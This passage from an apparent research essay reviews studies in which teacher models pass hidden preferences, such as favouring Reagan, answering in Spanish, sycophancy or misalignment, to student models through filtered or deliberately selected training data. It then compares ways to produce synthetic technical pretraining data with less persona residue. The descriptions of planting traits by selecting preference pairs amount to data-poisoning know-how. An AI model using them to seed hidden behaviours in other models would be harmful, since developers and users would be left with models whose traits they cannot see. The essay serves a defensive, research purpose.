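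Nemotron, a model from a different family, did not improve. It scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. But it began at 9.8%, close to the 9.1% a model would score by always giving the same number, as the test had equally many questions for each answer from 0 to 10. Nemotron therefore had almost no skill to strengthen, whereas Qwen already had some. Nemotron's different lineage may be only part of the reason it did not improve.

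### Preferences that cross in ordinary prose

The clearest transfer between model families came from ordinary writing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma 3 teacher answer everyday instructions briefly while favouring a particular person, country or religion. They then removed answers that mentioned or seemed to favour that target. After training on the remaining answers, Qwen3-14B showed a preference for Ronald Reagan in 96% of tests and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, while control students never did. Gemma 4, the student closest to the teacher by name, reached only 6%, so the effect wasn't simply stronger in more closely related models.

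Some of the preference probably passed through the meaning of words that the filter missed. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which describes a similar experiment, says that its setup "isn't strictly subliminal". When asked for a colour that describes joy, the teacher that favoured Catholicism chose gold, and the one that favoured the United Kingdom chose cornflower blue. The UK teacher also compared winter to "a grey, tweed cloak". Ordinary writing associates tweed with Britain, so models from any family could have learned the connection.

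The students' mistakes also suggest that the trait passes through meaning the two models share. Some students of a pro-Stalin teacher preferred Lenin, and some students of a pro-Catholic teacher preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. An accidental pattern in one model's weights would be unlikely to give a different model such a closely related preference. Draganov and colleagues also found that having another model paraphrase every answer, which changes much of the wording but keeps most of the meaning, did not reliably remove the effect.

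A reader of the earlier post tried to find the favoured subjects by giving Claude Opus 4.5 an explanation of the experiment and 1,000 answers from each dataset, without the most obvious examples. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and did not identify Catholicism or Reagan. The test was informal and had very few attempts, but it suggests that a strong model can find some of the missed meaning. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations reached a similar conclusion, and that their own results are consistent with it.

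Technical text gives a teacher less room for such associations. When Draganov and colleagues trained students on answers to very open-ended prompts, more than half of the test answers named the favoured religion, compared with fewer than 20% with moderately open-ended prompts. A statics exercise has one right answer and a few sensible ways to reach it. A textbook chapter is more open because its author chooses the examples, applications and warnings. The biosecurity chapters, for example, brought in indigenous peoples and tea drinking.

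### Selecting text instead of writing it

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects without having a teacher model write any data. They used an existing dataset that paired a chosen answer with a rejected one for each request. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on these pairs began to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. According to the abstract, the selected subsets produced the effects in models with different architectures.

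Hu and colleagues repeated the method with sycophancy and misalignment. Every student model they tested showed more of the chosen trait than it had before training, and more than it did after training on randomly selected pairs.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with an approximation. For a system prompt s, a request p and a response r, a model's log-probability for the response is roughly a product of two vectors:

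log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s).

The system prompt therefore changes the log-probability of one example by about ψ(p, r) · (φ(s) − φ(∅)), where ∅ means no system prompt. Even an example unrelated to Spanish usually has a small positive or negative change. Suppose 10,000 examples each have a change of size 0.01 with a random sign. The total would typically be about 1 in size, because a sum of terms with random signs grows with the square root of their number. If someone selects only the examples with positive changes, about 5,000 remain, and their total is about 50.

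In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain transfer between models by adding the assumption that ψ is roughly the same in all of them. This assumption seems more plausible for English sentences than for lists of random numbers. If so, it would help explain why preferences crossed between model families much more easily in prose.

The method also suggests a risk for developers who use a chat model to filter human-written text, because the model could favour pages that fit its own character. But Aden-Ali and colleagues selected for one behaviour on purpose, so their results don't measure how large this effect would be with an ordinary quality filter.

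### A student that starts from random weights

All the students in these experiments began as trained models, so they had already learned something about animals, politicians or Spanish. *It's All Training* and Minder et al. both trained models from random weights, but on text that openly displayed an assistant's behaviour or values. No published experiment appears to have trained a student from random weights on technical text whose teacher had a known hidden trait.

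Experiments with partly trained models hint at what might happen. In the soft-label experiments of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Pythia-160M students taken from pretraining step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost nothing from late-stage teachers. The ability to acquire a preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. With number lists, transfer stayed weak for much longer, then rose sharply at a point that varied between models.

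A new student would therefore probably be unable to pick up hidden traits at first. But it would keep training on its teacher's text for the rest of pretraining, so it would have plenty of time to pick them up after developing that ability. Pythia developed the ability while training on general web text, though, and a corpus with very little about people or animals might not have the same effect.

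The amount of data also matters. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with the same base model and a preference for cats. A student that updated all its weights named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained with LoRA at rank 1. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased, which corrects the rise and fall that Nief and colleagues had reported. Full training could pass on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. A developer who pretrains on tens of millions of synthetic pages has that much data, so a trait that fails to transfer in short full-training runs could still transfer during pretraining.

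The missing experiment would need only modest hardware at a small scale. The Pythia researchers pretrained seven models with 160 million parameters, each on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In a similar project, two versions of one chat model, one with an added trait and one without, could write technical chapters from the same prompts. The researchers would then train several student models from random weights on each set of chapters.

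Researchers would need to choose a trait that the student model could express. A model trained on almost no text about animals couldn't name a favourite animal, but it could prefer proof by contradiction or hedge results that are certain. To test for a self-conception, researchers could have the students continue openings in which the speaker is unidentified, and count how often the continuation presents the speaker as an AI.

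## Ways to produce technical data with less residue

Hidden residue is hard to detect in finished text, so developers may do better to limit the choices left to the teacher model. A chat model makes far fewer choices when it fills in a single table cell than when it writes a chapter on oscillations, where it picks the examples, the order of topics and every word.

Four large studies compare ways of producing synthetic text, but none measured persona residue. The researchers trained models on the text and reported benchmark scores or validation loss, which is the error in predicting text held back from training. These results show how much usefulness a developer might give up for a method that leaves less residue, but not which methods do.

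### Free generation with a stricter prompt

The easiest change is to tell the model in the prompt to return only the requested text. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DatologyAI's synthetic dataset BeyondWeb, includes a summarising prompt that ends "Do not say anything else." A system message in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* includes the instruction to respond "without adding additional notes". Neither study compared prompts with and without such a line, but adding one is unlikely to make the text less useful.

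A stricter prompt should remove many greetings and sign-offs, but the tone, hedges and choice of examples still come from the chat model, and the output may still be on the wrong subject. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* uses a prompt with instructions to turn a web page into a mathematical word problem and output nothing else. For a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, the saved "problem" is a question about who Williams was, and the "solution" is a short biography. Of 10,000 SmolLM2 outputs for this prompt, 23% contained no digits.

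Letting a model write freely does more harm than the prompt does. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a chat model produced textbooks by outlining ten chapters from a web page, then writing each chapter from the outline alone. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web pages did better than web pages alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens. However, the loss was measured on text that included film subtitles, novels and legal documents but no code or mathematics, so it penalizes textbooks for gaps that could be acceptable in a physics model.

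Cosmopedia shows a similar pattern. Used alone, it scored 10.33 in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared with 13.77 for DCLM, a filtered web dataset. Maini and colleagues instead mixed it with web text, at 40% of the total, which raised a small model's average accuracy from 50.7% to 52.2%. Free generation seems to work better as a supplement than as the only training data. This is a problem for a restricted model, because adding general web text would put people back into the training data.

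Some of the weakness may come from asking a model to write too much at once. Tao and colleagues had a language model rate complete books on a ten-point scale. Books written in one go scored 6.12. Books written section by section from a plan, but without source passages, scored 9.21, close to the 9.38 for books written with both a plan and source passages. They didn't train student models on these reduced versions, so the scores show only how another model rated the books.

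### Rephrasing human technical sources

When a chat model rephrases a human text, the topic, facts and numbers are already set, but the model determines the wording and can omit or add material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* includes a product page for a Porsche intercooler and a Wikipedia-style rewrite of it. The rewrite keeps most of the facts but ends by calling the part "an ideal choice" for owners who want better performance, a recommendation the original page didn't make. A search for assistant phrases would miss this sentence.

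Rephrasing doesn't reliably remove hidden residue either, since even faithful paraphrases have passed on a teacher's preferences to copies of the same model.

Plain rephrasing also improves usefulness less than its popularity suggests. The table gives scores from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* for student models trained on equal parts of rephrased pages and the original high-quality pages.

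| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Original pages and passages in textbook style | 11.81 |
| Original pages and summaries | 13.01 |
| Original pages and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |

Paraphrases and summaries outperformed their source text but not the best web dataset. Tao and colleagues found that rephrased documents only matched the human-written books they replaced (54.73 and 54.81). In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages. But with large data budgets, a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster.

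A developer has little reason to rephrase human text that is already clean. A human-written page of thermodynamics that mentions no people contains no residue from any teacher model, and paraphrasing it with one would add some for an uncertain gain. Rephrasing makes more sense for pages that mix technical content with anecdotes, or when clean pages run out.

Summaries can also replace some free generation. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise web pages. Student models trained on the summaries reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for Cosmopedia and 45.5% for repeated web text. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from denser information, which a developer can also get from summaries, where the facts come from the source pages rather than the teacher model.

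How developers assemble documents also matters, and it need not add model-written prose. Tao and colleagues trained one model on complete synthetic books and another on the same sections as separate documents. The complete books scored 55.90 and the separate sections 54.88. Joining sections from different books at random gave 54.89, so length alone didn't explain the gain. They trained each version only once, but the complete books also beat the randomly joined sections with a second model, Llama 3 8B. A developer could try for the same gain by arranging human-written sections to follow a human syllabus, though no one in these studies tried this.

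### Continuing a textbook with a base model

A base model can continue a chapter on damped oscillations from a title and an opening paragraph, without a chat template. Because the text contains no request, the model is unlikely to add a greeting or an offer of further help.

If the student starts as a copy of the same base model, the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights, so the earlier calculation for models with a shared start predicts no transfer. The calculation does not apply to a student that starts from random weights.

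But base models also have some assistant residue. Olmo 3's base model had reasoning traces in its training data, and Qwen2.5's sometimes generated text identifying itself as another company's chatbot. A base model from before chatbots were common would avoid most of this residue, but would contain less knowledge of physics.

A base model would also imitate everything else in human books, such as a preface thanking colleagues, an invented author or a historical anecdote, so the developer would have to filter out more references to people. It would probably be less accurate too, because it has learned to write what is likely to come next, including other people's mistakes. For exercises with answers that a program can check, the developer could generate many solutions and keep the correct ones, but there is no such test for an explanatory chapter.

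The available evidence on usefulness is indirect. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* tested a prompt that asks a chat model to continue a web page in the same style. Text from a 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.73, about the same as DCLM, and text from a 12-billion-parameter model scored 14.79. Maini and colleagues used a similar instruction and found that continuations were as useful as the same amount of fresh web text (both 46.2%). They caution that the model writing the continuations had been trained on far more text than the student, so it may have added knowledge of its own. Both studies suggest that continuing a document is a useful format, but both gave the model an instruction, so they don't test a base model working without one.

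### Tables and problem sets

Fixed formats did best in the Hugging Face comparison. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* used Gemma 3 1B to turn web pages into four formats. It trained students with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, either half or entirely synthetic. DCLM again scored 13.77.

| Format | Half synthetic | Entirely synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.31 | 15.20 |
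| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |

Maths problems performed almost as well without web text, which is encouraging for a restricted model. The other formats lost more. Reading comprehension accounts for about 60% of the drop for question lists and tutorials, and common sense for less than a tenth, according to the researchers' own breakdown, although they attribute the losses mainly to tests of everyday common sense. A restricted model could accept a loss of common sense, but even a physics model needs reading comprehension to understand the questions it is given.

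The researchers also warn that text laid out like a benchmark may raise benchmark scores without being better training data in general. The scores are also a poor measure of correctness. SmolLM2 got only 57.3% of its equations right, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3, yet the models trained on its output scored higher overall. A developer of technical data would have to check the arithmetic separately. Reformatting can also garble a fact that the source had right. When a model turned the intercooler page into questions and answers, one question was about the cooling area of the stock unit, and the answer given was "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

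A fixed format helps limit persona residue because it leaves few places for an assistant's conversational text. If a field should hold only a number, a program can reject anything else, such as a greeting. A program can also draw the values itself, as in the arithmetic templates of *It's All Training*. The model then doesn't choose the numbers, so traits can't spread through that choice, as a teacher model's preference for owls did to its student.

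Questions and answers keep the two-speaker structure of a chat, which plain tables avoid. Li, Bubeck and colleagues suspected that exercises taught phi-1.5 to converse. Maini and colleagues found only a small benefit from conversational text itself. Raising its share of a web corpus from 3.67% to 50% improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain had appeared by 20%.

A rigid format can also make data less useful for training. Across the generating models in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, more consistent formatting went with slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.29). In Maini and colleagues' long training runs, text in a single question-and-answer style gave early gains that levelled off. Developers need variety, but the teacher doesn't have to supply all of it. A program can pick one of 50 layouts at random for each exercise, which varies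 the layout without revealing anything about the teacher.

### A teacher of another lineage

Switching to a teacher model unrelated to the student may weaken hidden residue, because preferences have usually transferred less well between unrelated models, though they transferred more easily through ordinary prose. This mainly helps developers who adapt an existing model, since a student trained from scratch is already unrelated to any teacher. It doesn't reduce visible residue, because chat models from many companies open with "Certainly!"

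Usefulness puts few limits on the choice. Maini and colleagues gave the same rephrasing prompt to four models from different families.

| Rephrasing model | Its own benchmark accuracy | Accuracy of its student |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.0% | 48.9% |

All four students scored well above the 45.5% baseline, and the best one came from the weakest rephraser. The six model families in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* differed more. SmolLM2, the best, beat DCLM by almost four times as much as the worst family did, perhaps because its post-training included rewriting tasks. The models in that paper were much smaller, at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and small models may differ more in how well they follow a rewriting prompt.

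The teacher doesn't have to be large either, although studies disagree about the minimum size. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found almost no gain from teachers larger than 1 billion parameters. Two larger students scored 0.43 and 0.21 points higher with a 12-billion-parameter teacher, which could be chance. The clearest exception was a complicated prompt that asks for a plan before the rewrite, where a 4-billion-parameter teacher beat the 1-billion one by 0.86 points. Maini and colleagues gained 1.5 percentage points by going from 1 to 3 billion parameters and only 0.4 more at 8 billion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that an 8-billion-parameter teacher beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one.

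If a few billion parameters are enough, a developer could train a teacher model for this one job. The developer would fine-tune a base model only on pairs of pages and rewrites, without training it as a general assistant. People would have to write the pairs, because pairs written by a chat model would contain assistant persona residue.

### Proofs and programs that a machine checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, where statements can't include a needless "probably". Running a program on test cases is a weaker check.

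The checker ignores comments, however, and accepts almost any variable names, so a correct proof could still include a comment offering to explain the next lemma. A cleaning program can use fixed rules to delete the comments, rename the variables in order of appearance, standardise the spacing and sort steps that don't depend on each other. The program doesn't use a language model, so the cleaning adds no residue.

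Much technical writing doesn't fit this form. A checker can confirm that a solution satisfies the equation of motion, but not that the equation describes a real spring. A student model trained only on formal text also wouldn't learn to read a problem in English, so it would need English text from another source.

None of the four studies trained students on normalised proofs or programs, so how much normalising reduces the data's usefulness is unknown. The experiments on reasoning traces suggest the loss may be small, since removing self-talk seemed to lower scores by a few points at most when the steps stayed in order. The results on rigid formats suggest it could be larger, because normalising makes solutions more alike.

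### The argument from canonical form

The appeal of normalised solutions rests on an argument about information. It is reasoning, not an experimental finding.

Suppose that someone other than the teacher chooses a problem, a checker confirms the teacher's solution, and a fixed program rewrites it in canonical form, with names, comments and order normalised. If k different canonical solutions are possible, the teacher affects only which of the k appears. In symbols, let X be the problem, T the teacher's traits and C the canonical solution. Then

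I(T; C | X) ≤ H(C | X) ≤ log₂ k.

I is the number of bits of information about the teacher's traits that the solution can carry, and H is the uncertainty about which solution will appear. With k = 8, the limit is 3 bits per item. If the teacher instead had one bit of free choice at each token, a page of 830 tokens could carry 830 bits.

The spring exercise has about eight correct solutions, because each of its three steps can be done in two ways (2³ = 8). A solver can show that the motion is underdamped by comparing γ with ω₀ or b² with 4mk. The angular frequency can be written as √(ω₀² − γ²) or √(4mk − b²)/2m, and the halving time as ln 2/γ or 2m ln 2/b.

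Even with a small limit on the information in each item, a large corpus can carry a lot in total. A million items at 3 bits each could carry 3 million bits, or 375,000 bytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. That is far more than a prompt telling a model to love owls, which takes up less than a hundred bytes.

Even a very weak habit becomes clear at this scale. Suppose a trait makes the teacher take one of two routes 51% of the time instead of 50%. Each item carries about 0.0003 bits of information about the trait, and nobody reading a few hundred solutions would notice it. Over a million items, the teacher takes that route about 10,000 times more often than an unbiased one would. Chance typically moves the total by about 500, so the difference is 20 times the noise.

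The limit describes what an ideal observer could recover, which may be far more than a student learns. A student might pick up the 51% habit and nothing else. The calculation therefore shows only that the small number of bits per item doesn't rule out a student picking up a persona.

The limit also depends on conditions that are easy to break. If the teacher writes the problems, its traits can affect them too, which the formula leaves out. If developers drop the problems that the teacher fails to solve, a missing item becomes a ninth possibility and the limit rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Long solutions raise the limit much more. A proof with 100 independent choices between two routes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, so its limit is 100 bits.

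Developers can sometimes take the choice of solution away from the teacher. If they can list all eight solutions to the spring exercise, they can pick one by a fixed rule or at random. This isn't possible for programs in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

### The spring exercise under each method

The original example solution contained a cheerful opening, a needless "probably", a remark about being an AI and an offer of help. The table shows what could remain of these under each method, and what would still depend on the teacher. Its entries are expectations rather than actual model outputs.

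| Method | Visible residue that could remain | What the teacher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation with a stricter prompt | The "probably", and the remark about being an AI, since it shares a sentence with an answer | The values, the route and all the wording |
| Rephrasing a human solution | A new hedge or closing remark | The wording, and which details to keep |
| A base model continuing a chapter | Little from the assistant, but perhaps an invented author | The values, the route and all the wording |
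| A fixed format with values drawn by a program | A hedge in any field that allows sentences | The route and any short explanations |
| A chat model of another lineage | All four | The values, the route and all the wording |
| A checked solution in canonical form | None | One of eight routes, or nothing if a rule picks the route |

A developer could produce this exercise without a teacher model. A person writes the three formulas once, and a program picks random values for the mass, stiffness and drag and computes the answers, including for cases where the motion isn't underdamped. A chat model becomes useful when the corpus also needs a paragraph on why the amplitude decays exponentially, or a thousand different physical situations that lead to the same equation. Those tasks also leave the most room for the model's persona to show in the text.
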